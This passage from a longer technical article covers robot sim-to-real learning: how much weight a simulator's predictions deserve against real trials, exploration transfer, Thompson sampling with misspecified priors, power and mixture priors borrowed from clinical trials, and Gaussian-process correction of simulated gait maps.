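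*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) discusses the same asymmetry in people and organizations, where researchers call it the hot stove effect. People sample overestimated options again, which corrects the estimate, but mostly avoid underestimated ones. The paper shows that the bias remains even if a bad impression only reduces later sampling. Trying the new grasp occasionally would therefore help the robot but not fully remove the problem.

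Policy search selects for high simulated returns, so the first policy on the real machine will often do worse than predicted, and engineers will notice that the simulator overrated it. Nothing similar prompts them to look for a good policy that the simulator scored badly.

### When early mistakes are dangerous

A robot learns that an action is overrated only by trying it and failing, and some failures are too damaging to risk. If the new grasp also has a 5% chance of breaking the gripper each time, the ten or so trials needed to reject it will break the gripper with a probability of about 40%. If the engineers had counted the simulator's prediction as 100 trials, rejecting the grasp would take about 100 real ones, and a break would be almost certain. Overrated actions are therefore a worse safety problem than underrated ones, even though they are easier to learn about.

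*SPiDR* (2025) points out that domain randomization carries no safety guarantee and often fails to satisfy safety constraints in practice. Its method compares the next states that the randomized simulators predict and adds a penalty to an action's safety cost where they disagree, so training steers the policy away from situations in which the simulator is probably unreliable. This should work well when the disagreement reflects uncertain parameters. But if all the simulators share a structural error, their predictions can agree and still be wrong, and the penalty will be too small.

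Caution also has a drawback. Penalizing uncertain actions deliberately underrates them, so the robot will not learn that some of them are good. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) partly addresses this. Its policy learns about the distribution of returns as well as the average, so its tolerance for risk can change during deployment. An operator could start with a cautious setting and allow more risk as real data accumulate.

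Safety and learning speed do not always conflict. *SLowRL* (2026), which continues training a simulated jumping policy on a real robot, reports that safety constraints made learning more efficient. One plausible reason is that a fallen robot isn't collecting useful data.

### Why random noise may not be enough

The standard way to find underrated actions is to add randomness to the policy. This works for the two grasps, because one random choice is enough to try the new grasp. It can fail badly when the better option requires many correct steps in a row.

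Wagenmaker and colleagues illustrate this with a version of a combination lock. At each of $H$ steps, an agent can stay or leave. Leaving gives a reward of at most 0.5, with more for leaving earlier, and ends any chance of further reward. Staying gives nothing until the last step, when the agent has some chance of receiving 1. The simulator matches reality at every step except the last, where that chance is 25% in the simulator and 75% in reality. The best policy is therefore to leave at once in the simulator but to stay throughout in reality.

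To discover this, the agent has to reach the last step. Suppose it follows the simulator's policy but acts at random a fraction $\zeta$ of the time. It chooses to stay in half of its random actions, so it reaches the last step with probability $(\zeta/2)^{H-1}$. With $H = 20$ steps and completely random actions, that takes about 524,000 episodes on average. With 20% random actions, it takes about $10^{19}$ episodes.

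Wagenmaker and colleagues prove a general lower bound. They construct a simulator and two possible real systems, each within $e$ of it, that differ from each other only at the end of the lock. A learner that collects data with the simulator's policy plus random noise needs on the order of $2^H$ episodes. With fewer, its final policy will fall short of the best by at least $e/32$ in one of the two systems, however it analyses the data. They also prove an exponential lower bound for a common method that uses no simulator and explores by adding random actions to its current best guess.

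These are worst cases. Many tasks give some reward for partial progress, which a noisy policy can find and build on, and the shortfall in the bound is small when $e$ is small. But the lock shows that a simulator can be almost entirely right and still steer the learner away from the one place where the simulator is wrong.

### Transferring exploration instead of the solution

The remedy that Wagenmaker and colleagues propose is to use the simulator for learning how to explore. In the lock, a policy trained to reach every simulated state would include one that always stays. Since the simulator is right about all the earlier steps, that policy reaches the last step in reality on the first attempt. Their algorithm works as follows:

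1. In the simulator, train a set of policies that together reach as wide a variety of situations as possible.
2. In reality, follow one of these policies up to a randomly chosen step, then act at random until the episode ends. Spend half of the real episodes on this.
3. Fit a value function to the real data, working backwards from the last step, and derive a policy from it.
4. Use the remaining episodes to test this policy against the simulator's best policy, and keep the winner.

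The random actions in step 2 matter because actions with the same effect in the simulator may have different effects in reality. If three buttons do the same thing in simulation, an exploratory policy can cover all the simulated possibilities by pressing only one of them, and so never discover that another button works better on the real machine. Pressing buttons at random does discover this, and the search stays short because the exploratory policies bring the learner to within a few steps of the real states that matter.

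Their theorem guarantees that the number of real episodes grows only polynomially with the length of the task, under four conditions. First, both systems must have a low-rank structure, which means that the probability of each transition is an inner product of $d$ features of the current state and action with $d$ features of the next state. The learner has to know the simulator's features but not the real ones. Second, some simulated policy must be able to reach every direction in feature space, and a number $\lambda$ measures how easily. Third, the learner's set of candidate value functions must be rich enough to represent the result of planning one step ahead in either system. Finally, the per-step error must satisfy

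$$e \leq \frac{\lambda}{64\,d\,H\,A^3}$$

where $A$ is the number of actions.

The last condition is severe. For the lock used in the proof, the error must be below $1/(8192H)$, or about 2.4 millionths with 50 steps. The features have length at most 1, so $\lambda$ cannot exceed 1. With two or more actions, the simulation lemma then implies that direct transfer already loses at most $1/256$ of the maximum return under this condition. So the theorem proves an exponential saving only in removing a loss of less than half a percent. The guaranteed number of episodes is also proportional to $H^{16}$, which is about $10^{27}$ for 50 steps. The theorem is best read as a proof of principle. The method can work far outside these limits, as it did in the lock with the 25% and 75% chances, where $e$ is one half.

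Evidence from a real robot is more persuasive. Wagenmaker and colleagues had an arm push a 75-millimetre-wide puck from the centre of a surface to its edge. Policies trained in simulation failed on the real arm, even when the simulation included randomized friction and noisy observations. The team then compared two ways to continue training on the arm. Direct transfer trained the best policy from simulation further, on data which that policy collected. Exploration transfer also used data from 15 exploratory policies, which had been trained in simulation on a mixture of the task reward and a bonus for behaving differently from one another.

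After about 90 minutes of real training per run, exploration transfer had solved the task in 6 of 6 runs and direct transfer in 0 of 6. If the method made no difference, the chance that all six successes would come from exploration transfer would be 1 in 924. The exploratory policies pushed the puck more successfully, which gave the learner more useful data, while direct transfer settled on a poor solution. The experiment covers only one task on one arm, but it extends the theory in one respect. The lower bound applies only to a fixed policy with noise, and here direct transfer failed even though the policy kept learning.

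Two tests between pairs of simulators gave less uniform results. In the first, an arm holding chopsticks had to touch a hanging ball after the researchers changed the arm's control frequency and action limits. Direct transfer never earned any reward, while exploration transfer learned the task. The second task was to hammer a nail whose position and stiffness were well outside the training range. Direct transfer learned this task, but more slowly than exploration transfer and with a much lower final success rate.

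Exploration tolerates more simulator error because many different actions can produce useful data, but only a few solve the task. In the sliding puck example, the policy needs a simulated friction within roughly 15% of the real value to stop the puck within 7 centimetres of a target half a metre away. But a shot at almost any speed reveals the real friction, even if it misses, because the friction can be calculated from the launch speed and the distance the puck slides.

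In this example even the failed solution is informative, so direct transfer with some learning would probably be enough. Direct transfer becomes a problem when the failed solution gives no information about what to change, as when the chopsticks never touch the ball. An exploratory policy only needs to touch the ball a few times to give the learner something to start from.

In the theory, halving the acceptable loss halves the simulator error that the lemma allows for direct transfer. The error limit for exploration transfer doesn't depend on the acceptable loss, so a stricter target there requires more real episodes but not a better simulator.

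### Thompson sampling with a wrong prior

Thompson sampling, an algorithm from the 1930s, chooses what to explore as data come in, whereas exploration transfer fixes this in advance. It starts with a prior distribution over possible models of the world. Before each decision, it draws one model at random from the current distribution, takes the action that is best in that model, observes the reward, and updates the distribution with Bayes' theorem. It therefore chooses each action with the probability that the action is best under the current distribution.

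Thompson sampling can still try actions that the simulator underrates. In the grasp example, suppose the simulator predicts 40% for the new grasp and this prediction counts as 10 trials. Under this prior, the new grasp has a 10% probability of being better than the old one, so Thompson sampling initially tries it about one time in ten. If the prediction counts as 100 trials, the probability is only about 1 in 36,000. Whether the algorithm explores enough depends on how confident the prior is, and two results describe what happens when that confidence is misplaced.

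Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, study a choice between two actions when one of two models is true. They measure regret, the expected reward lost by not always taking the best action. Let $p$ be the prior probability of the true model and $T$ the number of decisions. In the worst case, regret grows as

$$\sqrt{T/p}\ \text{ for small } p, \qquad \sqrt{(1-p)\,T}\ \text{ for } p \text{ close to } 1$$

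The worst case for a poor prior is a good action that the false model underrates. Suppose one action has an average reward of 1/2 in both models, and the other is slightly better in the true model but slightly worse in the false one. A prior that favours the false model leads the algorithm to keep taking the first action. The results of that action are equally likely under both models, so the algorithm learns nothing about which model is true. Liu and Li's hard case for a good prior is a bad action that the false model overrates. Taking that action produces evidence against the false model.

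These results are fairly reassuring for a long deployment. Ignoring constant factors, a prior that gives the truth a 1% probability leads to a regret of about 1,000 over 10,000 decisions, or 10% of the maximum reward. Over a million decisions, regret falls to 1% of the maximum. Over 100 decisions, however, the formula gives a regret of 100, which equals the maximum reward. A prior that gives the truth a 99% probability would have a regret of about 10 over 10,000 decisions, a hundredth of the regret with the 1% prior.

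Short deployments need a different analysis. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, give the example of a news site that can recommend only a few articles before a new user leaves. They imagine many such users, drawn from a true prior, and an algorithm that works with a wrong one. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. With average rewards between 0 and 1, Thompson sampling with the wrong prior earns at most

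$$2T^2\delta$$

less than it would with the right one. The formula resembles the simulation lemma for a good reason. The wrong prior changes each decision with an average probability of at most $2\delta$, there are $T$ decisions, and a changed decision can affect up to $T$ units of reward.

If $\delta$ is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.5 out of 5 over five decisions and 2 out of 10 over ten. Over 50 decisions the limit is 50 out of 50, which is uninformative. Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors that lose about a quarter of this limit when there are many more actions than decisions, so the loss really can grow quadratically in the worst case. A $\delta$ of 0.01 is also hard to achieve. If real pucks weighed anything from 0.1 to 1 kilogram with equal probability, and the prior stopped at 0.4, $\delta$ would be 0.67, and the bound would guarantee nothing even for a single decision.

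Simchowitz and colleagues note that over a very long deployment, the prior only needs to give the truth some probability, however small. Structural error violates even that condition, because no simulator in the prior behaves like the real machine. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) classifies how Thompson sampling then behaves when there are two actions. In some cases its beliefs still settle on the better action, while in others they never settle and it keeps switching.

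The most troublesome case is when following a simulator's recommendation produces data that favour that simulator. Suppose one simulator describes slow walking fairly well and recommends it, while another does the same for fast walking. Whichever gait the robot tries, the data will favour the simulator that recommended it. Early luck can then decide which gait the robot adopts permanently, and if it is the worse one, the regret continues for as long as the robot runs.

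Engineers can make the prior wider to reduce the risk that it excludes the truth, but a wider prior leads to more exploration at the start. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) analyses problems in which the average reward is a linear function of the action and both the prior and the noise are Gaussian. Widening the prior adds a one-time amount of regret proportional to its width, after which regret grows at a rate that doesn't depend on the width. The experiments in *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) show a similar pattern, with heavy-tailed and skewed priors making early results more variable but leaving the long-run rate unchanged. A wide prior therefore suits a recommendation system that will make millions of decisions, because the added regret is spread over all of them. It is riskier for a robot that may break in its first dozen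 trials, since the extra exploration happens during those trials.

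## How quickly should real observations outweigh the simulator?

The wider the prior, the faster real trials outweigh it. The right width depends mainly on how far off the simulator usually is and how much a real trial's result varies by chance. A short calculation from these two quantities gives the effective prior size $n_0$.

### The weight that minimizes squared error

Let $\mu$ be a policy's true average score on the real machine. The simulator predicts $\mu + b$, where $b$ is its bias. The average of $n$ real trials has no bias, but it has a variance of $s^2/n$, where $s^2$ is the variance of a single trial. An engineer combines the two, giving weight $w$ to the simulator and $1-w$ to the real average. The expected squared error of the combination is

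$$w^2b^2 + (1-w)^2\,\frac{s^2}{n}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $w b^2 = (1-w)s^2/n$, and therefore

$$w = \frac{n_0}{n_0+n}, \qquad n_0 = \frac{s^2}{b^2}$$

This is the same weight as in the 90% example, but now $n_0$ has a value. It gives an expected squared error of $s^2/(n_0+n)$, the same as $n_0+n$ real trials would give without a simulator.

The formula is for the usual case, where the engineer knows roughly how large the bias tends to be but not its direction. In that case, $b^2$ is the average squared bias. If the engineer knew the bias exactly, it would be best to subtract it.

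When each trial either succeeds or fails, $s^2 = p(1-p)$ for a success rate $p$, which is 0.25 at one half. A simulator that is typically off by 20 percentage points is then worth $0.25/0.04$, or about 6 trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which proposes a test for comparing robot policies, notes that practical constraints often limit robot manipulation studies to between 10 and 60 trials. Over that range, the simulator's share changes as follows:

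| Typical simulator error | Effective prior size | Simulator's share after 10 trials | After 60 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 6 | 38% | 9% |
| 10 points | 25 | 71% | 29% |
| 5 points | 100 | 91% | 63% |

A good simulator should therefore get most of the weight throughout a typical robot study, while a poor one should get less than half from the start.

Giving the simulator too much weight is worse than giving it too little. Under the error formula, using the simulator reduces error if its weight is less than twice the best weight, and increases error if its weight is more than that. Suppose the simulator is typically off by 20 points, but the engineer assumes 5. After 10 real trials, the combined estimate has a typical error of 18 points, compared with 16 for the real trials alone. If the simulator is instead off by 5 points and the engineer assumes 20, the typical error is 10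 points, which is double the error at the best weight but still much better than 16.

*Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) gives the Bayesian version of the rule. A normal prior with variance $s^2/n_0$ counts as $n_0$ observations, and a beta prior counts as the sum of its two parameters. A 90% prediction counted as 100 trials is thus a Beta(90, 10) prior. Its standard deviation is 3 percentage points, so using it assumes that the simulator is typically off by only that much.

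The derivation assumes that the real trials are independent, that the true success rate stays fixed while they run, and that the simulator's error is unrelated to luck in the real trials. It also assumes enough simulated runs to make their sampling noise negligible. With $M$ runs, $b^2$ becomes $b^2 + s^2/M$ if simulated trials vary as much as real ones. If the simulator is typically off by 5 percentage points, 100 runs count as much as 50 real trials, and a million runs count almost as much as 100, the maximum.

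Squared error also treats overestimates and underestimates alike. An engineer worried about breaking a gripper should give an optimistic prediction less weight than the formula does.

The variance $s^2$ depends on what the engineers record. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, describes a difference between policies that takes 80 trials to establish if each trial is recorded as a success or failure, but only 18 if each gets a continuous score for progress. When each real trial is more informative, the simulator's prediction is equivalent to fewer real trials, unless the simulator's bias shrinks too.

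### Estimating the bias from earlier policies

Measuring the bias for a new policy would take the very trials that the prior is supposed to save. But engineers can estimate its typical size from earlier policies or tasks for which they have both a prediction and a real result. Let $m_k$ be the predicted success rate of policy $k$, and $y_k$ its success rate in $n_k$ real trials. The squared gap between them includes chance error in the real result, so the estimate subtracts it:

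$$\hat b^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(m_k-y_k)^2 - \frac{y_k(1-y_k)}{n_k}\right]$$

In the puck-pushing results of Peng and colleagues, the weight a simulator's prediction should get depends heavily on which earlier policies are included. Their two policies trained with domain randomization had gaps of about 2 and 16 points. From these, the formula gives a typical bias of about 5 points, so a similar prediction would carry as much weight as about 100 real trials at success rates near one half. Adding the policy trained on a single fixed simulator, which had a gap of 51 points, raises the typical bias to about 30 points and lowers the prediction's weight to about 3 trials.

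A new policy trained with randomization has more in common with the first two, but two gaps are very weak evidence. They are only about three times as probable with a typical bias of 5 points as with one of 20. With so few pairs, a small $n_0$ is safer because underweighting the simulator does less harm than overweighting it. The estimate can even be negative, which means that chance alone could explain the gaps, not that the simulator is perfect.

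The gaps will often have the same sign, because policy search favours policies that the simulator overrates. Engineers can subtract the average gap from each new prediction, then estimate $b$ from the remaining scatter plus the uncertainty in the average.

Medical statisticians make a similar calculation when they reuse data from earlier trials. *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) discusses a trial of the drug secukinumab that drew on 179 placebo patients from eight previous trials. The resulting prior for the placebo response rate was Beta(11, 32), so the 179 patients counted as 43. Neuenschwander and colleagues explain that earlier patients count for less because trials differ. The borrowed data still let the investigators give placebo to only 6 patients and the drug to 24.

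### Discounting simulated data by a fixed factor

Most models have more parameters than a single success rate, so a weighted average is not enough. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed a more general discount called the power prior. It raises the likelihood of the earlier data $D_0$ to a power $a_0$ between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by an initial prior $\pi_0$:

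$$\pi(\theta \mid D_0, a_0) \propto L(\theta \mid D_0)^{a_0}\,\pi_0(\theta)$$

At $a_0 = 0$ the earlier data have no effect, and at $a_0 = 1$ they count as much as new data. For success rates, *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* multiplies the old counts by $a_0$, so $r$ successes in $M$ earlier trials add $a_0 r$ successes and $a_0(M-r)$ failures to the initial beta prior.

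Simulated data need a far smaller exponent than earlier patients do. If a policy succeeds in 90,000 of 100,000 simulated runs, an exponent of 0.5 makes the simulator worth 50,000 real trials. For the simulator to be worth 6 trials, the exponent has to be about 0.00006, and doubling the number of runs means halving the exponent again. For normally distributed results, the exponent that reproduces the squared-error rule is

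$$a_0 = \frac{1}{1 + M b^2/s^2}$$

*The relationship between the power prior and hierarchical models* (Chen and Ibrahim, 2006) justifies the power prior in much the same way. A hierarchical model assumes that each source of data has its own true value and that these values follow a distribution across sources. The more the values vary, the smaller the matching exponent in the power prior.

Ibrahim and Chen advise against relying on a single value of $a_0$. In one example, they used an AIDS trial with 823 patients to help analyse another with 183. The 95% interval for the effect of the drug zidovudine included zero when they borrowed little from the larger trial and just excluded zero when they borrowed most heavily, although moderate changes in borrowing made little difference. If a robot team's choice between two policies also depends on which plausible value of $a_0$ it uses, the team needs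 more real trials.

A fixed exponent gives the simulator the same number of imaginary trials whether the real results agree with it or contradict it. An engineer who sees a policy fail repeatedly after a confident prediction of success would want to reconsider the simulator's accuracy as well as the policy's success rate.

### Dropping the simulator when real results disagree

Robust mixture priors, which Schmidli and colleagues introduced for clinical trials in 2014, combine an informative prior with a vague one. Bayes' theorem then shifts weight toward whichever prior predicted the data better.

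Suppose an engineer puts 80% of the weight on Beta(90, 10), the simulator's prediction counted as 100 trials, and 20% on a uniform distribution over all success rates. The robot then succeeds in 4 trials out of 10. Under the simulator component, the probability of exactly 4 successes is 0.00034. Under the uniform component, each of the eleven possible results has a probability of $1/11$, or 0.091. The simulator component's new weight is

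$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.00034}{0.8 \times 0.00034 + 0.2 \times 0.091} \approx 0.015$$

so it keeps about 1.5% of the weight. Each component also updates its own estimate, to 85.5% for the simulator's and 41.7% for the uniform one. The combined posterior mean is about 42%.

| Successes in 10 trials | Simulator component's weight | Posterior mean, mixture | Posterior mean, Beta(90, 10) alone |
|---|---|---|---|
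| 9 | 94% | 90% | 90% |
| 7 | 73% | 82% | 88% |
| 6 | 39% | 70% | 87% |
| 5 | 10% | 54% | 86% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 42% | 85% |

The estimate barely changes while the results roughly match the prediction, but drops quickly once they fall short. An engineer whose older controller succeeds 60% of the time would keep the new policy if it succeeded 6 times and abandon it if it succeeded only 5 times.

*Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) interprets a 20% weight on the vague component as a 20% chance that the earlier information conflicts with the new data. Engineers could base this weight on how often earlier predictions turned out badly wrong. When the conflict is strong, the exact weight matters little. Even with 95% of the initial weight on the simulator, the posterior mean after 4 successes would be only about 45%.

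No single effective prior size describes this mixture. Averaging the sizes of the two components gives about 80 trials, but a method based on the variance of the whole prior gives 2.4. Neuenschwander and colleagues similarly report that different methods give sizes from 0 to 25 observations for a mixture of two normal distributions. They propose testing each method by whether adding $N$ observations raises the expected effective size by exactly $N$. Their own measure passes, and the others they examined fail. For the robot, the table above is more informative than any of these numbers, because the mixture is meant to weight the simulator differently depending on the results.

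Making the vague component as wide as possible can keep real observations from outweighing the simulator, even though it seems cautious. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) cites warnings that a very large variance can preserve the borrowed belief even when it conflicts extremely with the data. Suppose a simulator predicts a walking speed of 1.0 metre per second, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The robot walks at 1.5, measured with the same standard deviation. The simulator component's weight falls from 80% to 6% if the vague component has a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, but rises to 98% if that standard deviation is 1,000. The wider component spreads its probability over so many impossible speeds that it puts almost none near 1.5. A success rate avoids this problem because it must lie between 0 and 1.

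### Checking for conflict

A separate check can show whether a prior and the data are compatible before anyone relies on the combined result. *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) distinguishes two problems. The prior may put most of its probability in the wrong place, which enough data can overcome, or no parameter value could have produced the data, in which case the model has to change.

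*Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) describes their check for the first problem. The check starts from a statistic that contains all the information in the data about the parameter, such as the number of successes. It then adds up the probabilities, under the prior, of all values of the statistic that are no more likely than the observed one. Under Beta(90, 10), the results no more likely than 4 successes in 10 are 0 to 4. Their total probability is about 1 in 2,600, a clear conflict. For 7 successes the total is 8%, which most analysts would accept.

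*Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) includes a method that uses this check to set the weight of the vague component, choosing the smallest weight that brings the total up to 5%. In the robot example, 4 successes in 10 would require a weight of about 11% on the uniform component, and the posterior mean would be 43%. After 7 successes there is no conflict, so the method would keep the simulator prior unchanged and estimate 88%.

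With few trials, a check like this will miss many real conflicts, so passing it is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate. For example, if the true success rate is 70%, the robot will succeed in 7 or more of 10 trials about 65% of the time, and in those cases the check will not flag a simulator that is off by 20 points.

### Tempering the real data

More trials cannot correct a prior that excludes the truth, as with the one-kilogram puck. One response is to slow the learning down, so that the posterior is less confident in a wrong answer. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood of the real data to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate:

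$$\pi_\eta(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)^{\eta}\,\pi(\theta)$$

With $\eta = 1$ this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and with $\eta = 0$ the data have no effect. With $\eta = 0.1$, the odds after ten pushes would still favour the wrong mass for the puck, but by only about five to one instead of nine million to one.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows that a small error in the noise model can also ruin predictions. In the experiment, the correct curve is a flat line at zero. Half the data points scatter around the line, and the other half lie exactly on it at a single point. The model can represent the line, but it wrongly assumes the same amount of noise everywhere. With 100 data points and polynomials of up to degree 50, standard Bayesian inference fitted a wavy curve and predicted badly.

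Their remedy, SafeBayes, chooses the learning rate by testing how well beliefs formed from earlier observations predict the next one. It picked a rate of about 0.4 and predicted well. A robot's log could have a similar pattern, with many nearly noiseless readings while the robot stands still and noisy ones while it moves fast. But Grünwald and van Ommen caution that further study is needed to determine whether the problem occurs in real data.

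Tempering also has limits. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) shows that the learning rate can affect predictions in small samples but has no meaningful effect once there is enough data for the posterior to concentrate. This is consistent with the polynomial experiment, where the trouble arose because the posterior had not concentrated. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) adds that a single learning rate cannot generally give the right amount of uncertainty for every parameter.

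Tempering discounts the real data, so it increases the simulator's influence. With the Beta(90, 10) prior and a learning rate of 0.5, 4 successes in 10 count as 2 in 5, and the estimate rises from 85.5% to 87.6%. If the problem is an overconfident prediction of the success rate, this is the wrong correction, and a smaller $a_0$ or a mixture is needed instead. Tempering makes more sense when the model linking parameters to real data is wrong, or when the trials contain less information than their number suggests.

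### When a real trial counts for less than one

Robot trials often share conditions such as the lighting, the camera calibration or the charge in the battery. The usual analysis ignores this. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), for example, follows a protocol that treats each attempt as an independent trial, although the operator does reset and randomize the scene every time. If any two trials have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ trials are worth only

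$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 50 trials are worth 8.5, and no number of trials is worth more than 10. A simulator worth 6 trials should then keep at least 38% of the weight, however long the session lasts.

Spreading the trials over several sessions helps more than extending one. If trials are correlated only within a session, five sessions of 10 trials give about as much information as 26 independent trials. To compare policies, *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) alternates them in random order under each starting condition, so that changes in lighting, wear and operator attention affect all of them about equally. This makes the comparison fairer, but the session may still differ from other days.

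Wear makes old trials out of date. Suppose the true success rate changes at random by a typical amount $d$ between one trial and the next. Including more old trials reduces chance error but adds error from changes in the robot since those trials. For small $d$, the best estimate is about as accurate as one from $s/d$ trials on an unchanging robot. If the success rate typically drifts by 10 points over 100 trials, then $d$ is 1 point and the limit is about 50 trials, even after years of operation.

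Engineers can approximate this balance by multiplying the counts of all past successes and failures by 0.98 before adding each new result, which is a power prior applied to the robot's own history. Whether to discount the simulator's imaginary trials as well depends on what the simulator represents. A simulator of a new robot will become less accurate as the real one wears. But after a repair, it may be a better guide than last month's data, and its weight should go back up. A schedule that only reduces the share of simulated data, such as the one used by As and colleagues, doesn't allow for this.

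The count $n$ should also include only trials relevant to the decision. A thousand grasps at the centre of a table are an imperfect guide to grasping at the edge. If the success rates in the two places typically differ by 10 points, the formula for $n_0$ applies to these real trials too, and all thousand are worth about 24 grasps at the edge. A simulator that is typically off by 5 points at the edge is worth about 100, so its prediction should get about four times as much weight. If the simulator's error is similar in both places, the thousand grasps may be more useful for measuring that error at the centre and correcting the prediction for the edge.

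## How can a model blend simulator predictions with real data?

Real grasps at the centre of a table are less informative about grasps at its edge, so a model trained on grasps at the centre should give the simulator more weight at the edge. A Gaussian process can calculate this weight for every input. It uses the simulator's prediction as its prior mean, and each real observation corrects that prediction, strongly for similar inputs and hardly at all for distant ones.

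### The simulator as a mean function

Let $M(x)$ be the simulator's prediction for an input $x$. The Gaussian process describes the gap between reality and this prediction. Before any real data arrive, the gap has an average of zero, and a function called the kernel gives its covariance between any two inputs. A common kernel is

$$k(x,x') = \kappa^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

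where $\kappa$ is the typical size of the gap and the length scale $\ell$ is roughly the distance over which the gap changes substantially. Suppose engineers observe real results $y$ at the inputs $X$, with noise of variance $s^2$. The posterior mean, in the form used by Kaushik, Desreumaux and Mouret (2019), in *Adaptive Prior Selection for Repertoire-based Online Adaptation in Robotics*, is

$$\mu(x) = M(x) + \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}\left(K + s^2 I\right)^{-1}\left(y - M(X)\right)$$

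and the posterior variance is

$$\sigma^2(x) = \kappa^2 - \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}\left(K + s^2 I\right)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$$

The last bracket in the mean lists how far each real result was from the simulator's prediction. The vector $\mathbf{k}(x)$ holds the covariances between the gap at $x$ and the gap at each tested input, and the matrix $K$ holds the covariances among the gaps at the tested inputs.

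In an invented example, a simulator with a friction coefficient of 0.3 predicts how far a puck slides at each launch speed. In one real push at 1.5 metres per second, the puck slides 30 centimetres instead of the predicted 38. The gap between real and predicted distances has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and a length scale of 0.5 metres per second, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres.

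| Launch speed (m/s) | Simulator (cm) | After one real push (cm) | Standard deviation (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 | 12 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 38 | 30 | 2 |
| 2.0 | 68 | 63 | 8 |
| 2.5 | 106 | 105 | 10 |
| 3.0 | 153 | 153 | 10 |

At the tested speed, the simulator's prediction gets only 4% of the weight. The rule $n_0 = s^2/b^2$ applies again, with $\kappa$ in place of the typical bias $b$, so the prediction counts as much as $4/100$, or 0.04, of a real push. Half a metre per second away, the correction is 61% as large. By 3.0 metres per second it has vanished, and the model's prediction matches the simulator's. At that speed, a Gaussian process with a mean of zero would predict that the puck does not move.

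The accuracy of the prediction at 3.0 metres per second depends on why the puck fell short, which one push cannot show. If the real friction coefficient is 0.38, the puck will slide only 120 centimetres at that speed, more than three standard deviations below the prediction. If instead a sticky patch near the launch point takes the same energy from every push, the puck will fall 8 centimetres short at every speed, which is within one standard deviation of the prediction at 3.0 metres per second.

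### Searching a map of simulated gaits

The input $x$ can also be a whole behavior, with $M(x)$ as its simulated score. Intelligent Trial & Error, the algorithm that helped a six-legged robot walk after losing a leg, works this way. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) describe how they built its table of simulated gaits. Each gait has 36 parameters, which set the size and timing of the joint movements. They summarized each gait by the fraction of time that each of the six legs touches the ground, rounded to one of five values, which gives 15,625 possible kinds of gait. A search program repeatedly altered a stored gait at random, simulated the result, and kept it if it was faster than the stored gait of the same kind. After 40 million simulations, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer, the table contained about 13,000 gaits.

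When the real robot slows down, it searches the map in a loop:

1. Choose the gait with the highest predicted speed, plus a small bonus for uncertainty.
2. Walk with it for five seconds and measure the speed.
3. Use the Gaussian process to correct the predictions for this gait and similar ones.
4. Stop once the best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

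Cully and colleagues ran this 40 times for each type of damage. The table compares the median speeds with those of a standard hand-designed gait.

| Damage | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait found by the search (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg unpowered | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The search took a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds. The simulator modelled an intact robot, so it greatly overrated gaits that relied on the damaged legs. Each failure lowered the predictions for similar gaits, so the robot then tried a different kind. When one leg was missing, some of the gaits that had used that leg least were still fast.

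The simulator helped most by supplying a map of varied gaits that might work, and its predictions of their speeds added about 30% to the speed the robot reached. Cully and colleagues removed parts of the algorithm in turn and tested each version on a simulated robot with one leg missing. After 17 trials, the full algorithm reached 0.26 metres per second. With the same map but an equal starting prediction for every gait, the search reached 0.20, about the same as picking gaits from the map at random (0.21). Without the speed predictions, the Gaussian process had to learn the overall shape of a six-dimensional space, and 17 trials were too few to sample it. Searching the 36 parameters directly, without a map, reached only 0.04.

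The method also depends on the map containing a suitable behaviour, because the Gaussian process can correct the scores of stored behaviours but can't add new ones. In one test, an eight-jointed arm had to drop a ball into a bin after one of 14 kinds of damage. It succeeded in every run for 12 of them, but in only 60% and 80% of runs for the other two, because their solutions were not in the map.

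### Choosing among several simulated priors

Engineers can also simulate likely problems in advance, such as each possible missing leg or several kinds of stairs, and build a map for each. The robot then has to find out which map fits its situation. *Bayesian Optimization with Automatic Prior Selection for Data-Efficient Direct Policy Search* (Pautrat, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2017) points out that if the robot picks the map under which its real results so far are most probable, it tends to pick one in which nothing works, because the first few trials usually go badly.

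Their solution multiplies the likelihood by the expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a new trial would beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero. For each prior $P_i$ and candidate gait $x$, the score is

$$\mathrm{EI}_i(x) \times p\left(y \mid X, P_i\right)$$

and the robot tries the gait with the highest score under any prior.

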